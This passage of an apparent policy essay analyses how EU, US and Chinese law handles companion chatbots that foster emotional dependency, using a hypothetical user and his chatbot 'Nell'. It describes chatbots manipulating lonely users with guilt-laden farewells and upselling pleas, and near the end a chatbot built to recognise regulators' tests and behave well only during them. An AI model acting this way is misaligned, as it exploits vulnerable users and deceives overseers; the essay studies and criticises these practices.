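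The threshold of significant harm is still an obstacle. Tomas has lost sleep and most of his evenings, has paid for a subscription, and isn't speaking to his brother. An authority might find these harms significant when taken together, but the trials would offer little support, because the average effects they found on attachment and loneliness were small. A few people can be seriously harmed even when the average effect is small, and the ban requires harm to only one person, but the authority would then have to prove what happened to that person.

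In his main criticism of the act, Krook accepts that it covers harm that accumulates, but doubts that it will stop a chatbot from worsening someone's state of mind over weeks, months or years through conversations that each seem insignificant. None of Nell's nightly messages caused Tomas significant harm on its own, and by the sixth month it is difficult to say which of his decisions did. An authority could treat all the messages as one continuing practice, and the guidelines' remarks on accumulation would support that reading. Roeingh (2026), in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*, raises the same problem for companies, which would have to test a product for harm that may appear only after long use.

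Krook also argues that the act relies too much on telling people they are talking to an AI, because this disclosure doesn't prevent attachment and may even deepen trust. The experiments on labels support the claim about attachment better than the claim about trust.

Boine argues that European law rests on mistaken assumptions about human rationality and free will, and that its ban on manipulation therefore misses many manipulative practices. The wording of Article 5(1)(a) supports this argument. It assumes that a person would have made an informed decision without the system's interference, and it protects that decision. This does little for Tomas if Nell has changed what he wants, so that he now prefers her to the pub quiz and can explain why.

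Her objection is weaker where the company has given explicit instructions to stop people from leaving, because the purpose of those instructions is clear without a theory of rationality. An authority with the instructions and records of some badly harmed users would have a plausible case under Article 5(1)(a). However, the act would not compensate those users. They can complain to an authority, but any fine goes to the state.

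### Pressure as an unfair commercial practice

The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 prohibits businesses from misleading or pressuring consumers, and it has a general clause for other unfair practices. An authority does not have to show significant harm, but in most cases it must show that the practice was likely to make the average consumer take a "transactional decision" they would not otherwise have taken.

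In EU consumer law, the average consumer is reasonably well informed, observant and circumspect. In the 2024 *Compass Banca* case, the EU's Court of Justice held that this standard does not rule out cognitive biases. When a company directs a practice at a particular group, the practice is judged by its effect on the average member of that group. If Hearth advertised to lonely people, an authority could therefore ask how the average lonely person would respond to Nell.

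The directive has a separate rule for consumers who are particularly vulnerable because of "mental or physical infirmity, age or credulity". None of these applies to Tomas unless a court treats his falling for Nell as credulity, so the rule on targeted groups is probably more useful to him.

A transactional decision is a decision about whether, how and on what terms to buy, pay for, keep or give up a product. A decision about the annual plan qualifies. The Commission's 2021 guidance on the directive also includes a decision to carry on using a service, for instance by scrolling through a feed, so staying to answer Nell's last question would count too, even if it costs nothing. Declining the pub quiz and refusing to ring his brother are not decisions about a product, so consumer law covers them only indirectly.

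The ban on aggressive practices comes closest to covering Nell's case. A practice is aggressive if harassment, coercion or undue influence significantly impairs the consumer's freedom of choice. Undue influence means exploiting a position of power to apply pressure, even without a threat. Article 9 requires authorities to consider the timing and persistence of the pressure, obstacles to ending a contract, and whether the trader knowingly exploited a misfortune grave enough to impair the consumer's judgement.

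Nell's hints about voice calls were persistent, and they worked at half past twelve at night. It is less certain that Hearth held a position of power over Tomas. The usual examples involve a debt or a salesman who won't leave. Here, a court would have to accept that a customer's affection for a product can give its maker power over him. This extension is reasonable, since the pressure works because of the affection, but it has little precedent.

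Because the trader must know of the misfortune, good data protection would weaken the evidence against a company. Hearth's database records Tomas's divorce, which helps to show that the company knew. A competitor that stored nothing and sent every customer the same plea could say that it knew of no misfortune.

The directive also has a blacklist of practices that are unfair in all circumstances, and one entry closely resembles Nell's plea. It bans telling a consumer that the trader's job or livelihood will be in jeopardy if he doesn't buy, evidently because lawmakers in 2005 thought guilt was an unfair way to sell things. But the entry doesn't cover a plea about loneliness, so if Nell says she will be lonely without the user, the authority must still prove undue influence.

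Consumers harmed by an unfair practice can claim compensation, a lower price or an end to the contract, so Tomas might at least get out of his annual plan. The national authorities that enforce the directive have brought few cases about emotional design, which SciencesPo's clinic and BEUC blame on an "outdated paradigm". The European Commission similarly notes in the explanatory memorandum to its *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) that the directive was conceived before the "data and attention economy".

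### Testing three chatbots

The Paris students and BEUC tested Replika, Character.AI and Snapchat's My AI to see how these laws relate to real products. They posed as vulnerable users in various situations and examined the content of the replies, the handling of data, problems for consumers, and features that encourage dependency.

The three services failed in different ways. Replika had strong guardrails but fostered dependency. When asked "Would you like to be my girlfriend?", it replied "I'd love that" and said it had thought about asking the same thing. Character.AI allowed deception and sexualised content without adequate protection. My AI restricted its features for younger users, but the testers still had concerns.

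Replika's result shows that a company can do well at blocking dangerous content and still build a product that people find hard to leave. A regulator that tested only for sexual replies or advice about self-harm would have rated Replika fairly well.

The tests can't show how often this happens or how it affects people. A student playing a lonely user for a few sessions does not become dependent, and there was no comparison group using a plainer chatbot. Companies also change their models frequently, so the findings describe the services as they were that winter. The recorded replies are real, but BEUC campaigns for stricter consumer law and had reason to look for gaps in the current law. The legal clinic's conclusion that a practice exploits users is also an opinion, not a ruling that the practice broke the law.

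The clinic wants the AI Act to recognise dependency and emotional manipulation as harm even when nobody is physically hurt. It also wants the Digital Fairness Act to ban addictive features, exploitative personalisation and chatbots that pose as licensed professionals.

### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

The Commission published its proposal for that act on 11 November 2026. It would repeal the 2005 directive, carry over its main rules and add a chapter on digital practices. The proposal is not yet law. The European Parliament and the member states have yet to take positions, according to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), and the rules would apply only twelve months after entering into force. The German government has objected and would rather amend the existing directives than create a broad new law, according to *欧盟拟向“成瘾设计”开刀* (2026), from the Chinese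 financial news site 东方财富网.

The new act would apply directly in every member state, unlike a directive. This would let the Commission itself investigate the largest cross-border cases and fine companies up to 6% of their worldwide turnover. A company like Luka could then face one European authority instead of 27 national ones.

Several changes would help someone like Tomas. In *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) welcome a clause confirming that continuing to use a service is a transactional decision. This would settle the point about Nell's last question, which currently depends on guidance. They also note that vulnerability could result from personal circumstances as well as from categories such as age.

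The new wording on vulnerability covers "any specific misfortune or circumstance of such gravity as to impair the consumer's judgment". Divorce and isolation might qualify. But Tomas's loneliness would have to be severe enough to impair his judgement, and an authority would need some way of telling. In *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), who works for the digital rights network EDRi, complains that being vulnerable is apparently "no longer enough". She argues that exhaustion, distress or loneliness can change how anyone responds to commercial pressure.

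Article 10 of the proposal would prohibit any trader from designing an online interface in ways likely to deceive or manipulate consumers. The EU's Digital Services Act has a similar rule, but it covers only online platforms, so it would probably not apply to an app like Hearth, where people talk only to the company's own character. A persona's wording is arguably part of the interface, although such rules typically target buttons and menus.

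According to Punto Informatico's *Digital Fairness Act*, a leaked draft would also blacklist ten deceptive patterns, including repeatedly pressing consumers to change a choice they have already made and sending notifications that falsely suggest someone has contacted them. Hearth's nine o'clock message, "I've been thinking about you", looks rather like the second of these. Hearth would answer that Nell really did send it. The dispute would then be about whether a scheduled message from a fictional character counts as contact from someone, which the list's drafters may not have considered.

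Article 17 addresses dependency more directly. Fernandes and Palumbo (2026) note in *From Buzzword to Legal Category* that this proposal and the KIDS Act, a separate proposal on children, are the first EU legislative texts to use "addictive design" in their operative provisions. Domínguez de Olazábal describes Article 17 as recognising that autoplay, endless scrolling, engagement streaks and certain AI interactions can encourage compulsive use. 东方财富网 reports that the leaked draft included AI systems that simulate a relationship to keep people interacting.

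For adults, the main remedy is an option to turn addictive features off. The Commission considered having them off by default for everyone but rejected the idea, partly because it would disrupt business models and consumers' experience. In the Commission's consultation, 58% of the people who supported EU action on addictive design wanted consumers to opt in. Domínguez de Olazábal compares the likely result of an opt-out to cookie banners, which companies made so difficult to use that people blamed the law.

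The comparison suits companion chatbots because an off switch has the same weakness as the right to withdraw consent. By the time Tomas needed the switch, using it to stop Nell saying she missed him might feel like hurting her. It would still help some people, particularly if it let them stop the pleas without losing the companion. But a company could also cite the switch as a defence. Domínguez de Olazábal wants lawmakers to make clear that a feature can be unlawfully manipulative even when users can turn it off.

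The proposal also does less about personalisation than the Commission had considered. The preferred option in its impact assessment included a general ban on personalised advertising that exploits consumers' vulnerabilities, but according to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, the article on advertising omits this ban. Another article would prohibit personalised prices that are reasonably likely to harm people whom the trader knows "with reasonable certainty" to be minors or vulnerable. That might stop Hearth from charging its most attached customers more. But traders would not have to collect extra data to find out who is vulnerable, which protects privacy but also gives them a reason to avoid finding out.

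### The Federal Trade Commission

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair or deceptive practices without showing any misuse of data. In September 2025 it ordered Alphabet, Character.AI, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI, but not Luka, to explain how they run their companion chatbots.

The orders covered matters that the Italian authority left out of its Replika decision. The commission asked how the companies make money from engagement, how they design and approve characters, and how they test for harm, especially to children, before and after launch. It also asked about age limits and personal data. But it used a power meant for studies, which leads to a report, not a penalty. A comparable study of social media services ran from December 2020 to September 2024.

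Complaints from outsiders are less certain to lead to action, because the Federal Trade Commission has no duty to act on them. It also normally keeps its investigations confidential. Besides the complaint about Replika's design, the Consumer Federation of America and other groups complained in June 2025 that characters on Character.AI and Meta's services posed as licensed therapists. In January 2025 the commission itself referred a complaint about Snapchat's My AI to the Department of Justice, citing alleged risks to young users, but it published little about the evidence.

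The commission's powers are well suited to false claims of this kind. If a chatbot says it is a qualified psychologist, an ordinary deception case may be enough. If a clingy persona tells no important lies, the commission would have to show that the practice is unfair, meaning that it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits. Hearth would say that Tomas could have deleted the app on any evening. Under the commission's 1980 policy statement, emotional harm also will not ordinarily make a practice unfair. The commission could argue that dependency makes an injury hard to avoid and that lost money and sleep are more than emotional harm. A case about an adult's slow isolation would still be unusual for the commission.

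State authorities can use their own consumer laws. Utah sued Snap in June 2025, and its complaint included allegations about My AI.

### Suing the makers

Families have sued under a different body of law, product liability, which can make a manufacturer liable for a defective design or a missing warning. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI in Florida over the death of her son Sewell, who was 14 and had become attached to one of its characters. Other families have since sued. SciencesPo's clinic and BEUC summarise the recurring allegations as sexual content involving minors, characters that turned children against friends and relatives, and features that created dependency.

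In May 2025 a federal judge let most of Garcia's case go ahead. The judge accepted that the app could be a product where Garcia's claims concerned its design and not the ideas its characters expressed. She also declined, at that early stage, to treat the chatbot's output as speech protected by the First Amendment. Critics of the compliance framing draw a similar distinction between how a chatbot engages people and the information it handles or conveys.

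In January 2026 Character.AI and Google, which had also been sued, agreed to settle with Garcia and with families in several other states on undisclosed terms. No jury tested the claim, and the settlement doesn't establish whether a persona that creates dependency is a defect.

The cases against OpenAI concern a general assistant. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued the company in California. They alleged that ChatGPT had fostered his dependence on it and helped him plan his death. Seven more suits followed in November, most of them about adults. Some of the plaintiffs were surviving users who said that ChatGPT had reinforced their delusions. OpenAI denied causing Adam's death in its answer to the Raine suit, saying that he had broken its terms of use and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than a hundred times.

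These suits can expose design decisions, test results and internal warnings that no privacy notice would contain, because plaintiffs can request them in discovery, when each side must hand over relevant documents. But the cases that reach court involve deaths, suicide attempts or severe mental illness, and even then plaintiffs must show that the chatbot contributed to the outcome. Tomas has no such injury, and an American lawyer would probably tell him that his case would cost more to bring than it was worth.

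The EU's new Product Liability Directive will cover products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product and lets people claim compensation for medically recognised damage to their psychological health. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect or a causal link where technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. This gives the clinic some of what it asked for on compensation and the burden of proof. If Tomas were diagnosed with depression, he could try to show that a defect in Hearth had caused it, but he could not claim under the directive for friendships he had never formed.

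## What do laws written for companion chatbots require, and what do they cost in privacy?

Most of the laws that might help Tomas were written for other products, and only a few legislators have written rules specifically for companion chatbots. When Negreiro and Anaç (2026) reviewed the subject for the European Parliament's research service in May, very few countries had proposed such laws and the EU had no specific framework. California and New York already had statutes in force. China's rules took effect in July, and in September the European Commission proposed the KIDS Act, which has an article on chatbots.

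All four apply to the conversation itself, so an authority can act without finding misuse of data. But some protections work only if the company learns more about its users, such as their age or how attached they have become.

### California and New York

California's SB 243, *Companion chatbots* (2025), took effect in January 2026. It defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that gives adaptive, human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs, including by sustaining a relationship across multiple interactions. The definition depends on a system's capabilities, not how the company markets it, so a general assistant may also qualify. The act excludes bots used only for purposes such as customer service or productivity, video-game characters that can discuss only the game, and simple voice-controlled speakers.

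The operator must tell users that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person would otherwise take it for a human. It must have a published protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, and refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. If the operator knows a user is a minor, it must disclose that the chatbot is AI and remind the user at least every three hours to take a break. It must also take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or telling the minor to engage in sexual conduct.

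The act doesn't mention dependency. Tomas knows that Nell is software and has never written about suicide, so Hearth could obey SB 243 in full without changing Nell's persona. The bill as introduced would have required companies to take reasonable steps to prevent their chatbots from giving unpredictable rewards or encouraging more use. An analysis by the California State Assembly describes another version that required outside audits. Neither duty is in the final act.

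Anyone injured by a violation can sue for an injunction, legal fees and the greater of their actual losses or $1,000 per violation. From July 2027, operators must also report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention on their protocols and the number of crisis referrals they made. The reports must not contain personal information.

New York's law has applied since November 2025. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *“Personality vs. Personalization” in AI Systems*, the law requires a similar protocol for suicidal thoughts and self-harm. Operators must also tell users they aren't communicating with a human at the start of an interaction and at least every three hours during sustained use. Unlike California's break reminders, these notices also go to adults. The state's attorney general enforces the law and can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day.

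New York defines an AI companion partly by its memory. The definition covers systems that retain information from earlier sessions to personalise the interaction, ask emotional questions without being prompted, and keep up a dialogue about personal matters. If a court decides that a system must do all three, a companion that acted needy but stored nothing would fall outside the law, even though a warm persona can probably make people attached without memory.

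Both states rely heavily on reminders, which did little in the experiments on AI labels. The suicide protocols are more useful, but they don't address the months that may lead up to a crisis.

### China's measures

China's Interim Measures for the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services deal with emotional dependence more directly. The Cyberspace Administration of China and four other authorities published the final version on 10 April 2026, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services*. The measures took effect on 15 July.

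China Daily reports that China's rules strengthen protection for minors and the elderly, and set requirements for personal information, security assessments and the filing of algorithms with the authorities. The rules also support uses such as elderly care. They bar providers from generating content that harms national security or incites people to overthrow the socialist system, so rules that protect lonely users also extend political censorship to their private conversations. Duball reports in *China's regulation on AI companions takes force* that the measures limit how models may behave and hold providers liable if they don't comply.

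The draft shows in more detail how the regulators thought about dependency. As Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?* explains, China's cyberspace administration released it on 27 December 2025, and it applied mainly to services for the public in mainland China. Comments closed on 25 January, and the authorities could change the text before adopting it, so the provisions below may not have become law.

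Under the draft, providers could not make it a design goal to replace users' social lives, control their psychology or make them addicted. They had to assess users' emotions and how dependent they were on the service, and intervene if they found extreme emotions or addiction. After two hours of continuous use, a pop-up had to suggest a break. If a user spoke clearly of suicide, a staff member had to take over the conversation and contact a guardian or emergency contact.

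The draft also required providers of emotional companionship to offer an easy way to leave, barred them from obstructing users who wanted to go, and required them to stop promptly when someone asked to leave by pressing a button or using a keyword. These rules would address the guilt-inducing farewells that De Freitas and colleagues found, without requiring anyone to judge whether the user is dependent.

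In contrast, the duty to assess dependence set no threshold. A provider would have had to decide for itself whether three hours a night with Nell counted as addiction. The official aims of the final measures are well publicised, but there is little public evidence yet of their effect on users. Fudan University's *Using Institutional Safeguards to Prevent the Risks of Artificial Intimacy* (2026), an August commentary, lists emotional dependence among the risks that had grown more prominent before the measures took effect.

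### Article 14 of the KIDS Act

The European Commission presented the KIDS Act on 17 September 2026. Its *Proposal for EU KIDS Act* lists protecting minors from "risky digital services and AI systems" among the act's purposes. Most news coverage focused on the rule that children under 15 could not open their own social media accounts, which Dreyer's *Der geplante EU KIDS Act* describes as only a small part of a text with more than 40 articles. The act would protect everyone under 18 and apply to any covered service that people in the EU can use, wherever the company is based.

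Article 14 covers AI companions and general conversational chatbots that minors can access. It would impose the same duties on both. Providers would have to:

- avoid features and behaviours that simulate interpersonal relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies"
- refrain by default from using information from a minor's earlier conversations in later ones, except where safety requires it
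- assess the risks before release and monitor them afterwards, though micro and small companies would be exempt from the monitoring
- give parents tools to enable and control access for children under 13

A social network, video platform or game could not turn on its built-in chatbot automatically or display it prominently. It also could not encourage minors to use the chatbot, and it would have to make opting out easy. These rules would considerably affect a product like Snapchat's My AI.

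The ban on designs likely to create dependency is easier to apply than the AI Act's ban on manipulation, because an authority would not need to prove significant harm or a distorted decision. It could read Hearth's instructions to keep users talking, test the replies and argue that they were likely to make a teenager dependent. Euractiv's *L'EU Kids Act vise les chatbots IA trop amicaux* reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, summed up the aim by saying that chatbots could no longer act as "human friends" to minors.

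The word "likely" is hard to apply. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, a warm chatbot led to about one extra person with signs of dependency for every 23 who used it. An authority might consider that enough to count as likely for a product with a million teenage users, while a company would reply that a result affecting one person in 23 is unlikely. The trial's participants were adults, and the signs were at best early ones.

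Roeingh doubts that the line between attachment and dependency can be drawn clearly, since comforting a lonely teenager is part of what makes a companion useful. He sees a grey area where a companion acts hurt at a goodbye, claims nobody could replace it, or discourages the child from seeing friends and family. Regulators could turn these examples into a workable test, because all three behaviours are visible in the chatbot's replies. A companion that does none of this and is simply kind and available all night is much harder to judge.

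Roeingh also objects that Article 14 doesn't expressly cover model training, although training can make a chatbot agreeable and human-like. This gap seems less serious, because a provider would be responsible for its system's behaviour whatever caused it, and would have to retrain the model or limit that behaviour in some other way.

According to *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU's Digital Rulebook?* (Galissaire, 2026), the authorities that supervise the AI Act would also enforce Article 14, while data-protection authorities would remain responsible for personal data. A data-protection authority like the Garante would therefore no longer have to interpret data-protection law broadly to cover a chatbot's clingy persona. But both kinds of authority would be responsible for a chatbot's memory, so they would need to coordinate.

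| Law | Who is covered | Treatment of dependency | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 243 (California) | Users of all ages, with extra duties when the operator knows the user is a minor | Not mentioned | Injured people, through the courts |
| New York's companion law | Users of all ages | No definition or ban, only regular notices | The attorney general |
| China's measures | Users of human-like services in mainland China, with extra protection for minors and the elderly | The draft required providers to assess it but set no threshold | The cyberspace administration and other authorities |
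| KIDS Act (proposed) | Everyone under 18, and adults whose age the provider has not established | A ban on designs likely to create it, with no clear line between dependency and attachment | Authorities under the AI Act, with data authorities responsible for personal data |

The European Parliament and the member states still have to agree on the KIDS Act, and its preparation has drawn heavy criticism. Marsh (2026), in *The EU KIDS Act Shows What's Wrong with Europe's Tech Policymaking*, found crossed-out text and an unfinished list of health benefits in the Commission's official analysis of the Act's impacts. He thinks the Commission decided to propose a new law first and looked for the justification afterwards. He quotes the legal scholar Michael Veale, who wants the Commission to withdraw the proposal and issue a more workable one.

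The act would also bar children under 13 from holding a social media account but let them use an AI companion if a parent allowed it. *What Teenagers' AI Use Reveals About the EU Kids Act* (Galissaire, 2026) questions whether any evidence supports this more lenient treatment of chatbots. It describes a survey of 970 French children aged 11 to 17 and 1,138 parents. Among the 11- and 12-year-olds who used generative AI, 14% said they confided in it. Parental supervision will be weak if parents don't know how their children use chatbots, and parents underestimated how often children of that age used general chatbots, with 26% reporting weekly use compared with 40% of the children.

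Of the teenagers who used AI companions, 59% said they spent more time on them than they would like, compared with 45% for general chatbots. Galissaire warns against reading this as addiction, but the figures suggest that companions deserve at least as much attention as general assistants. There is also a case for laws that cover both. Andrew McStay, who studies emotional AI, argues in Tech Policy Press that the traits that produce dependency also occur in general assistants, and that a chatbot doesn't have to be erotic to tell a lonely teenager "no one else will understand."

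### The memory problem

Suppose a 15-year-old tells her AI companion on Tuesday that nobody sat with her at lunch, and on Wednesday it asks whether lunch was any better. The question makes the companion seem to have been thinking about her, and if it asks every day, she may begin to save her news for it. The explanatory part of the KIDS Act gives two reasons for restricting this kind of persistent memory. It lets a system accumulate sensitive information, and it can reinforce harmful patterns of interaction over time.

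Suppose she writes on Tuesday that she has thought about killing herself, and on Wednesday only that she can't sleep again. A chatbot without memory would probably suggest less screen time. One with access to Tuesday's conversation could ask her directly how she is and give her a crisis number. Roeingh uses a similar example to explain why a ban on memory needs a safety exception, and Article 14 contains one.

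Only the first of the act's two reasons concerns privacy. The second would apply even if Lena and her parents had consented, the company had encrypted all her data and nobody else ever saw it. A company can usually satisfy data minimisation by saying that its companion app needs the data for personal conversation, but under Article 14 that justification would not be enough, at least for minors' default settings.

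Utah has a comparable rule for mental-health chatbots. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, suppliers there may not use what a user writes to decide whether to show them an advertisement, which product to advertise or how to present it. Such rules reduce a company's influence over the user by limiting how it uses data that it may lawfully hold.

The evidence that limiting memory would reduce dependency is fairly weak. Memory made little difference to closeness in the studies by Kirk and colleagues and by Akbulut and colleagues, though both involved adults and lasted a month or less. If Article 14 restricted memory but allowed a needy persona, it would probably leave the larger cause of attachment in place, so the ban on dependency-creating designs matters more.

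The safety exception creates its own difficulty. A company can't know on Tuesday which remarks will matter on Wednesday, so it could claim that safety requires it to remember everything. One solution would be to separate the two uses of memory:

1. A safety program checks each message for signs of serious danger.
2. If it finds any, it stores a short dated note, such as "mentioned suicide, 3 March", in a separate file.
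3. The program consults this file when new messages arrive and can add a crisis number or a direct question to the reply.
4. The companion's persona never receives the note, so it can't use it to seem closer to the user.
5. The software deletes the note after a fixed period.

Lena's companion would delete what she said about lunch but keep any signs of danger. The company would still hold a highly sensitive list of teenagers who had mentioned suicide. The list would be health data under the GDPR, and a leak could affect the people on it for years.

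### What age checks reveal

The KIDS Act's duties would apply unless the provider had established that a user was over 18, so an adult who wanted a companion chatbot with memory might have to prove their age first. California's extra duties apply only when the operator knows that a user is a minor. This avoids compulsory age checks but also gives the operator a reason not to find out users' ages.

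The European rule, Article 14, wouldn't protect someone like Tomas, because Hearth has checked that he is an adult. If he had refused the check, Hearth would have had to treat him as a minor and give him a version of Nell that had memory off by default and made no pleas, which might have suited him better.

Writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, Schmon (2026) objects in *EU Kids Act Won't Keep the Internet Accountable and Trustworthy* that the act would expand intrusive age verification and undermine all users' privacy. In *Vier unbequeme Fragen an den Kids Act*, Meineck (2026) summarises a related complaint from Veale that even harmless services might have to check ages.

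How much an age check reveals depends on the method. Uploading a passport gives the company or its contractor a name, a photograph and a document number. In October 2025 the chat service Discord said that hackers might have obtained images of identity documents from about 70,000 users, who had submitted them in disputes about their age. Estimating age from a face requires a face scan instead of a passport, and is least reliable for people close to the age limit. Software can also estimate age from the way someone writes, but it has to analyse their conversations.

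Companion apps have particular reason to avoid linking accounts to identity documents, because a leaked list that connected passport names to sexual role play could be used for blackmail.

In a less intrusive method, a bank or public body that already knows the user's age issues his phone a digital certificate confirming only that he is over 18. The phone presents the certificate to Hearth, which doesn't learn his name, and a well-designed system also prevents the issuer from learning that he opened a companion app. The EU has been developing an age-verification app of this kind. This method removes much of the privacy problem, but adults without a suitable phone or documents can't use it, and a teenager can still borrow a parent's device.

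If young people can evade a ban, it may reduce privacy without protecting them. Marsh criticises the Commission for giving little attention to evasion, even though its own analysis notes evidence of limited effects in Australia. He also cites British polling in which fewer adults supported a social media ban when the question mentioned age verification.

### Watching for dependency

A duty to detect dependency requires much more intimate information than an age check. Most safety tests assess a single reply, but Nguyen and colleagues argue that over-reliance becomes visible only as a pattern across conversations. In the transcripts they studied, only 9.8% of users' messages contained any of the 14 behaviours they looked for. Software that looked for such patterns would have to read everything a person wrote, and keep some record of it, to find the few relevant messages.

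SB 243 also requires some reading of private messages, since an operator can't refer a suicidal user to a crisis line without detecting what he wrote. But the software can respond to that message and then delete it, and only the number of referrals goes into the annual report. Assessing a user's "degree of dependence", as the Chinese draft required, means keeping a profile of his emotional life, including his sleeping hours, his quarrels and how often he mentions friends.

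Nguyen and colleagues found that openly available language models could detect 12 of the 14 behaviours satisfactorily in at least one set-up. They ran the models on their own machines, so no outside company received the conversations. They are less sure that the results hold for behaviours that appeared in only a few users, which included the signs closest to dependency.

When few users are dependent, most of a detector's alarms can also be false. Suppose an app has a million users and 1% of them are dependent. A detector that flags 90% of the dependent users and 5% of everyone else would flag 9,000 people correctly and 49,500 wrongly, so about 85% of its alarms would be false. These numbers are invented, but any detector for an uncommon condition has this problem unless it wrongly flags very few people.

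Role play would make the mistakes more frequent. Nguyen and colleagues removed 41 of 155 transcripts by hand because they consisted only of storytelling, in which a character's despair is weak evidence of the user's. A detector on Character.AI would have to tell the two apart automatically, millions of times a day.

The harm from a false alarm depends on how the company responds. An unnecessary pop-up is a nuisance. If an employee takes over the chat, a stranger reads a private conversation. If the company calls a parent, it may out a gay boy to a father who will throw him out of the house. Meineck reports Veale's warning that the KIDS Act could endanger children in difficult families, and Marsh thinks the Commission is too confident that LGBTQ+ children would benefit overall.

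Users would also adapt. People who know that certain words alert staff may stop using them, even when they need help. People often confide in chatbots because they expect not to be judged or reported, so a system that reports too readily could lose the disclosures it depends on.

Nguyen and colleagues recommend graduated responses, which become stronger only when several signs recur together. After a first sign, the chatbot might stop ending its replies with a question. If the pattern persisted, it might suggest that the user call a friend. This would make errors less harmful, but the software would still have to monitor the user over time. A company could reduce the loss of privacy by running the detector on the user's phone, showing the result only to the user and letting them switch it off.

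### Paternalism towards adults

Legislators can restrict what children use without much philosophical difficulty, but to restrict what adults use, they have to explain why a man who likes talking to a companion chatbot such as Nell should talk to it less.

John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that a person's own good is not sufficient reason to interfere with him. But he allowed one exception. If someone is about to cross an unsafe bridge and there is no time to warn him, a bystander may pull him back, because the person crossing doesn't want to fall into the river. Philosophers call this soft paternalism. It protects people from choices they aren't really making, rather than overriding their real choices as hard paternalism does.

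A rule against manipulative farewells is hardly paternalistic, even in the soft sense. Tomas has already decided to go when he says goodnight, and the rule stops Hearth from working against that decision. A compulsory limit of one hour a night would be hard paternalism, since it would apply even if he had thought carefully and wanted three hours. China's two-hour reminder and New York's notices are milder, because the user can ignore them. An intervention triggered by a dependency score is harder to classify, because it is soft paternalism if he can't stop and hard paternalism if he doesn't want to, and the software may not be able to detect which is the case.

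A ban on warm personas would also take them away from people who benefit from them. The experiments on loneliness suggest that companions are comforting partly because of their caring manner. An adult who lives alone and has no realistic prospect of more company could reasonably object to a ban imposed because other users can't cope.

Similar worries have influenced legislation for children. On the day Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 243, he vetoed a stricter Californian bill, AB 1064, because its broad restrictions might unintentionally have banned minors from using such products entirely. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, written for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank, Ambrose (2026) counts nearly 100 state bills on chatbot safety. She thinks many copy ineffective ideas from social media policy, such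 as age verification and blanket bans, and prefers transparency, parental controls and safeguards against documented harms.

That approach respects users' freedom, but it depends on parents guiding their children and on researchers documenting harms. In the French survey, only 32% of parents felt sufficiently supported in guiding their children's use of AI. No trial has followed slow isolation from beginning to end, so legislators who wait for it to be fully documented may wait a long time.

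### Taking a companion away

New rules can also hurt people who already have a companion chatbot. Nguyen and colleagues cite the Replika episode and research on the closure of the Soulmate app, after which some users reported grief, anxiety and trouble sleeping.

Article 14 could have a similar effect even if the app stayed open. If it came into force overnight, a 16-year-old who had talked to the same character for a year could find that it had no memory of her. The same could happen to an adult whom an age check had wrongly classed as a minor, and who might not know why.

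Character.AI's gradual phase-out of open-ended chats for under-18s offers one model for a gentler transition. The company announced the change in October 2025, about a month ahead, and limited teenagers to two hours a day at first, then less. The Chinese draft would have required providers to give notice before withdrawing human-like features. Legislators could go further by letting existing users export their conversations and say goodbye, and by exempting existing accounts from the strictest limits. The exemption would leave the most attached users with the least protection for a while, but a sudden change is also most likely to harm them.

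### Duties that need no monitoring

Protecting users requires much less surveillance if the law regulates what the product does, whatever the user's condition. A rule that no companion may claim to suffer when someone leaves would protect Tomas, Lena and every other user equally, and Hearth could follow it without knowing anyone's age or mood.

JCOTS's *Supplementary Report* (2026), from the Virginia legislature's commission on technology and science, recommends regulating design features rather than content, with defaults that protect privacy and options to suit users' preferences. It also recommends reviewing a law's effects after enactment. By comparison, the first review of the KIDS Act would not come until 2030.

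A regulator can check such rules without reading anyone's messages. Every month, it could repeat the farewell test by De Freitas and colleagues, with a language model playing the user, and publish the results. It could also demand the instructions given to the persona. A company might program its chatbot to recognise the tests and behave well only during them, as Volkswagen did with its diesel engines, so the regulator would also need access to the system that customers use.

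Applying the same duties to all users would also reduce the need for age checks. The KIDS Act requires these checks largely because adults and minors would get different products. If guilt-inducing farewells were illegal for all users, companies would need to check age only for features that still differed between adults and minors, such as sexual content or memory.

Short tests can't reveal harm that takes months to develop, and design rules won't help someone who becomes dependent on a companion that never begs or flatters. To find out how often this happens, a regulator would need long-term evidence about real people, but it wouldn't have to watch every user. Nguyen and colleagues used donated conversations, and a regulator could pay volunteers to share their chats and answer questions about their friendships for a year or more.
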